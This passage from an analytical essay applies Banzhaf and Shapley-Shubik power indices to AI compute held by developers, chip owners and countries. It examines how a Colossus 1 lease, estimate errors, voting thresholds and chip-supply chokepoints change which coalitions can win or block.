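The total R is 6,127, so a coalition needs more than 3,063.5 to win. OpenAI and DeepMind, with 3,326 together, are the only pair that can win. The next strongest pair, OpenAI and Anthropic, has 2,933. Either OpenAI or DeepMind can also win with any two of the other three companies, since even the weakest such coalition, DeepMind with Meta and SpaceXAI, has 3,194. The three smaller companies lose because they have 2,801 together.

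There are seven minimal winning coalitions, and every company belongs to at least one, so all five are essential and none could be eliminated under the model's rules. But only OpenAI and DeepMind could make themselves safe by transferring resources to a single partner. To bring OpenAI up to half, SpaceXAI would have to transfer 1,320.5, more than twice what it has, so it would need other companies' help to divide its attackers.

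### The Banzhaf index

An actor is either essential or not, whereas the Banzhaf index measures how often winning coalitions depend on it. The lawyer John Banzhaf popularised the index in 1965 to criticise weighted voting in local government. To calculate it, an analyst lists every winning coalition and marks each member whose departure would make that coalition lose. An actor's index is its number of marks divided by the total for all actors. An inessential actor has an index of zero.

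The five developers can form 16 winning coalitions, with 28 marks in total. OpenAI and DeepMind have eight each. Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI have four each, because each is decisive only when it joins one leader and one of the other two small companies. All three therefore have an index of 4/28, or 1/7, although Anthropic uses almost twice as much compute as SpaceXAI.

The same coalitions would win if the companies held 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 units and needed four to win. Anthropic has more chips than SpaceXAI, but any losing coalition of the other three companies that would win by adding Anthropic would also win by adding SpaceXAI. If the other four holdings stayed the same, SpaceXAI would keep its index of 1/7 with any amount of compute between 354 and 1,140.

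Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different index in 1954. It measures how often each actor turns a losing coalition into a winning one when the actors join one at a time, across every possible order. It gives OpenAI and DeepMind 30% each and the other three 13.3% each. The numbers differ slightly, but Anthropic and SpaceXAI are still equal, as they would be under any index that depends only on which coalitions win. Both indices count coalitions that rival companies might never form.

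Adding more actors changes the result more than switching indices does. If the model includes everyone with AI chips, the total at the end of 2025 was about 16 or 12 million H100-equivalents, depending on how long chips take to install. With a total of 16 million, even the five developers together can neither win nor block, while with 12 million they have a 51% majority.

### After the SpaceX lease

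Moving 300, roughly the size of the Colossus 1 lease, from SpaceXAI to Anthropic leaves SpaceXAI with 315 and Anthropic with 1,490. Any two of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic can then win, and no winning coalition needs Meta or SpaceXAI. The weakest of these pairs, DeepMind and Anthropic, has 3,073, only 9.5 more than half the total.

The outcome depends on how much compute changes hands:

| Compute moved | OpenAI | DeepMind | Anthropic | Meta | SpaceXAI |
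|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 130 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 |
| 131 to 290 | 5/13 | 3/13 | 3/13 | 1/13 | 1/13 |
| 291 or more | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Meta loses all its influence through a deal it took no part in. A lease of 200 would have raised OpenAI's index from 29% to 38%, although OpenAI would have gained no chips. OpenAI could have won with either DeepMind or Anthropic, while those two could not yet have won together.

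The weighted voting that Banzhaf criticized on the county board of Nassau, New York, worked the same way. Six members had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, and a motion needed 16. A motion could pass only if at least two of the three members with the most votes supported it, and any two of them were enough, so the other three members' votes never affected the outcome.

SpaceXAI's index of zero understates its power, because SpaceX still owns the chips. If SpaceX took them back, Anthropic would fall to 1,190 and could no longer win with only OpenAI or only DeepMind. Cape Fear Advisors reports that the contract allows this after a notice period. 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026) reports that Musk responded to November news that Anthropic might stop renting after mid-2027 by saying SpaceX would be happy to have the compute back, but that he expected the opposite.

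The lease may also have moved more usable compute to Anthropic than SpaceXAI gave up. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting the site to its other data centres because of communication delays and mismatched chips. In the extreme case where Colossus 1 added nothing to SpaceXAI's strength in a training race, SpaceXAI had only 315 before the lease too, and OpenAI and Anthropic could already beat the other three by 2,933 to 2,894.

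Anthropic may not have wanted the site for training. It promised in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that the new capacity would directly benefit paying subscribers. In that case, the lease would help Anthropic in a training race only by freeing other chips for research.

### Errors in the estimates

The margin of 9.5 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the five estimates. DeepMind's 90% interval runs from 1,008 to 2,549. If DeepMind's true figure is at the top of its interval and OpenAI's is at the bottom of its own, 1,251, then without the lease R is 6,601 and half is 3,300.5. DeepMind can then win with any one of OpenAI (3,800), Anthropic (3,739) or Meta (3,545), but not with SpaceXAI (3,164). The only minimal winning coalition without DeepMind is OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, with 3,437. SpaceXAI is therefore inessential, and DeepMind's index rises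 to 1/2.

If the errors are reversed, OpenAI has 2,185 and DeepMind 1,008. OpenAI's index is 1/2, and SpaceXAI is inessential again. Both cases are unlikely. If the two errors are independent, each case has about a 1 in 400 chance of both estimates being at least this far off in the stated directions.

Much smaller errors can also change which coalitions win. Epoch AI has to guess how much of Anthropic's power capacity consists of Trainium2, an Amazon chip that does less computing per watt than Anthropic's other chips. The estimate for Anthropic is about 1,300 if the share is 20% and 1,110 if it is 80%. After the lease, DeepMind and Anthropic win if the share is 20%, because they have 3,183 and half the total is 3,118.5. If the share is 80%, they have 2,993 and half the total is 3,023.5, so they lose, and Meta and SpaceXAI become essential again.

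Definitions can also change which coalitions win. If OpenAI gets credit for the machines Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models, OpenAI's total could rise by a quarter to 2,179. OpenAI and Anthropic could then win together even without the lease, and OpenAI's index would be 5/13.

### Compute owned

OpenAI and Anthropic own too little compute to count when power is measured by ownership. Of the original five, that leaves Google with about 5,000, Meta with about 2,300 and SpaceX with about 550. Google has 64% of their total and is predominant.

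This leaves out the companies that own most of the chips OpenAI and Anthropic use. A more natural set of actors is the five largest owners, which hold 71% of the world's AI compute according to Epoch AI. Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, Microsoft 3.5 million, Amazon 2.5 million, Meta 2.3 million and Oracle 1 million. The total is 14.3 million, so a coalition needs more than 7.15 million to win. Google can win with any one of Microsoft, Amazon or Meta. Those three can also win without Google, with 8.3 million. Google's index is 1/2, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have 1/6 each, and Oracle is inessential.

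Google's lead depends heavily on its TPUs, which Epoch AI estimates at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with an interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. At the low end, Google would own about 4.1 million H100-equivalents across all its chips. It could still win with Microsoft alone, but not with only Amazon or only Meta. Google and Microsoft would then each have an index of 2/7, and Oracle's would rise from zero to 1/7, the same as Amazon's and Meta's.

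### Countries

The United States is predominant if power is measured by where the chips are. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves 18% for everyone else. No coalition of other countries can block the United States, since all of them together have only 28% of that compute.

Smuggling does not change this. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of compute had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Even if the data had wrongly counted all 1.6 million as American instead of Chinese, the American share would fall only to about 64%.

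When power is measured by the number of AI models, by contrast, neither China nor the United States is predominant. Akimitsu reports that Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in one dataset for 2025 and American organisations released 68, both short of the 83 needed for a majority. China would need partners with four models and the United States partners with 15, so a few smaller countries could decide the outcome. But this measure gives a minor release the same weight as the best model in the world. Stanford's yearly survey, which counts only notable models, lists 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones.

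China is predominant when power is measured by usage. In July 2026 Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many developers' models, and American developers' models accounted for 33%. Akimitsu cautions that these figures cover a single platform at one point in time. They leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they probably understate American usage.

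Depending on the measure, the United States is predominant, China is predominant, or neither is, even with the same countries and the same rule for winning. Hosted compute is the best measure for a contest over who can train the next generation of models. OpenRouter's figures are more useful for showing whose models developers choose when they can switch easily.

### Chokepoints

Suppose a coalition wins if it can keep the production of leading AI chips above half its present level. The production stage where its share is smallest limits its output. Taiwan alone can block, because the rest of the world does only about 10% of advanced packaging. South Korea can too, because SK Hynix and Samsung together make nearly four-fifths of high-bandwidth memory.

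The Netherlands, home of ASML, can block only new chip factories. This power matters in a contest over the next several years but hardly at all in one that ends next spring.

These countries host only a small part of the world's compute, and none could come close to winning under that measure. Their vetoes also hurt some actors more than others. Epoch AI modelled a disruption in Taiwan and a break in trade, and estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

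### Thresholds above one half

When winning takes more than half of the total, only a group with exactly half can block without winning. The five developers' total of 6,127 is odd, so no group can have exactly half, and every group that can block can also win.

The two differ when the threshold is higher. For example, attackers might insist on a 90% chance of success, which under the Tullock function requires two-thirds of all resources if the exponent γ is about 3.2, and three-quarters if it is 2. Or the five developers might negotiate a limit on training runs that takes effect only when companies with more than two-thirds of the compute have signed.

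At two-thirds, a coalition needs more than 4,084.7 to win and at least 2,042.3 to block. Anthropic and Meta have 2,186 between them, so they can block, although they are far from able to win. The table counts all 32 possible groups of the five developers, including the group with no members, using the figures from before the lease:

| Threshold | Groups that win | Groups that block | Smallest blocking groups |
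|---|---|---|---|
| One-half | 16 | 16 | OpenAI with DeepMind; either of them with any two others |
| Two-thirds | 8 | 24 | Any pair except Anthropic with SpaceXAI and Meta with SpaceXAI |
| Three-quarters | 4 | 28 | OpenAI alone; DeepMind alone; any two of the others |

At a two-thirds threshold, the companies' indices follow the order of their holdings more closely. OpenAI and DeepMind have 3/11 each, Anthropic and Meta have 2/11 each, and SpaceXAI has 1/11.

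At a three-quarters threshold, OpenAI and DeepMind each have a veto, and a winning coalition needs both of them and two others. Yet the Banzhaf indices are 2/7, 2/7, 1/7, 1/7 and 1/7, the same as at one-half, where no actor has a veto. The index measures each actor's share of influence but not how easy it is to reach an agreement. To find out who can stop an agreement, a modeller should therefore look at the blocking coalitions.

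DeepMind narrowly has a veto, with 1,583 against the 1,531.75 it needs. The American majority in hosted compute is more secure. With a two-thirds threshold, the United States would still win alone, though not if its true share were 64%. With a three-quarters threshold, it would need a partner, and the other countries could block it only if they all acted together.

### Winning on several resources at once

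Suppose a contest requires more than one resource, and a coalition wins only if it holds more than half of each. A coalition can then block by holding at least half of any one resource, because the actors outside it hold at most half of that resource and cannot win. A single actor therefore has a veto exactly when it holds at least half of some resource.

For example, a coalition of the five developers could be required to both use and own more compute than its rivals. Owning more would matter if the companies that rent out compute began to take sides. Under this rule, Google has a veto, because it owns 64% of the compute the five own. The minimal winning coalitions are Google with OpenAI, and Google with any two of Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. Google's index rises from 2/7 to 6/11, OpenAI's falls to 2/11 and the others have 1/11 each. Of the 32 possible groups, 12 can win and 20 can block.

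OpenAI and Anthropic own almost nothing, but they keep some power in this contest because Google can't win on the use measure without another actor's help. Adding Microsoft and Amazon to the model would remove Google's veto, since Google owns far less than half of the larger total.

Among states, each additional resource can create a new veto:

| Resources a coalition must win | Countries with a veto |
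|---|---|
| Hosted compute | United States |
| Hosted compute and high-bandwidth memory | United States, South Korea |
| The above and advanced packaging | United States, South Korea, Taiwan |
| The above and EUV machines | United States, South Korea, Taiwan, Netherlands |
| The above and gallium | United States, South Korea, Taiwan, Netherlands, China |

In the first row, the United States can win alone and China is inessential. In the last row, winning requires all five to agree, so each has an index of 1/5, and China's index equals that of the United States. Neither country's number of chips changes between the two rows.

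This result is also a weakness, because a modeller can give almost any country a veto by adding something it makes to the list of chokepoints. Gallium, like any other chokepoint, belongs on the list only if nobody could find another source before the contest ended. By that test, the list for a contest of a few months may contain only hosted compute. For a five-year contest, it probably includes the chokepoints held by South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but China's hold on gallium might have weakened by then.

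### False precision

A critic could say that all these sums are falsely precise. They are exact but rest on Epoch AI's rough estimates, and in the model a difference of one chip can determine whether an actor is safe or eliminated. After the lease, for example, DeepMind and Anthropic together have 3,073, only 19 more than the other three companies' 3,054.

The intervals allow a rough estimate of how much that gap is worth. If each error is independent and roughly normal, an estimate's standard deviation is the width of its 90% interval divided by 3.29. Combining the five gives

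√(284² + 468² + 266² + 314² + 45²) ≈ 686

for the difference between any two sides that the five companies might split into. A gap of 19 is so small beside this that the chance that DeepMind and Anthropic really are the stronger side is about 51%. For OpenAI and DeepMind, which lead the other three by 525, it is about 78%.

Five companies can split into two sides in 15 ways. Before the lease, ten of these splits have a gap large enough to identify the stronger side with at least 95% confidence. In these ten, no company is predominant, Anthropic and Meta cannot win together, and SpaceXAI cannot win with any single partner. The other five splits are too close to call. In each of them, two companies face the other three, and the pair is either OpenAI with DeepMind, Anthropic or Meta, or DeepMind with Anthropic or Meta.

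The true uncertainty may be smaller than this calculation implies, because the errors are not fully independent. Epoch AI warns that two companies' intervals can overlap even when it is clear which company is ahead. For example, it considers Anthropic "almost certainly well behind OpenAI" at the end of 2025, despite their overlapping intervals.

Better estimates would not remove the uncertainty about the scale, however. Suppose the figures for compute used were exact. The modeller would still have to decide whether power grows in proportion to compute, more slowly or faster:

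| Power of each developer | OpenAI | DeepMind | Anthropic | Meta | SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of compute | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Compute | 2/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 |
| Square of compute | 5/13 | 3/13 | 3/13 | 1/13 | 1/13 |

On the square-root scale, any three companies can win and no two can. On the squared scale, OpenAI and Anthropic beat the rest.

The figures are also a year old. Other forecasters quoted by Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have five or six gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, up from about 1.9 and 1.4. If both companies' compute quadrupled during the year while the other three tripled theirs, OpenAI and Anthropic could win together without any lease, by 11,732 to 9,582.

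So the objection defeats any claim that rests on a narrow margin, including the claim that the lease made Meta inessential. It is much weaker against the findings that the United States is predominant in hosted compute, which would hold even with an error of 20 percentage points, and that Taiwan can block new chips, which requires only a share above half. The sums are most useful for finding out which conclusions depend on a disputed number.

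The table summarizes the cases using the central estimates. A coalition needs more than half to win unless otherwise noted. The row for the best public model uses scores from early December 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead.

| Measure | Smallest winning coalitions | Can block alone | Inessential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used | OpenAI and DeepMind; either with any two others | Nobody | Nobody |
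| Compute used, after the lease | Any two of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic | Nobody | Meta, SpaceXAI |
| Compute used, with DeepMind at the top of its interval and OpenAI at the bottom | DeepMind with OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta; those three together | Nobody | SpaceXAI |
| Compute used, two-thirds needed | OpenAI and DeepMind with Anthropic or Meta; either leader with all three others | Nobody | Nobody |
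| Compute used, three-quarters needed | OpenAI and DeepMind with any two others | OpenAI, DeepMind | Nobody |
| Compute owned by the same five | Google | Google | The other four |
| Compute used and owned | Google with OpenAI; Google with any two others | Google | Nobody |
| Best public model | Anthropic | Anthropic | The other four |
| Compute by host country | United States | United States | All other countries |
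| New chips and new factories | Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands together | Each of the three | All other countries |
| Hosted compute and all four chokepoints | United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands together | Each of the five | All other countries |
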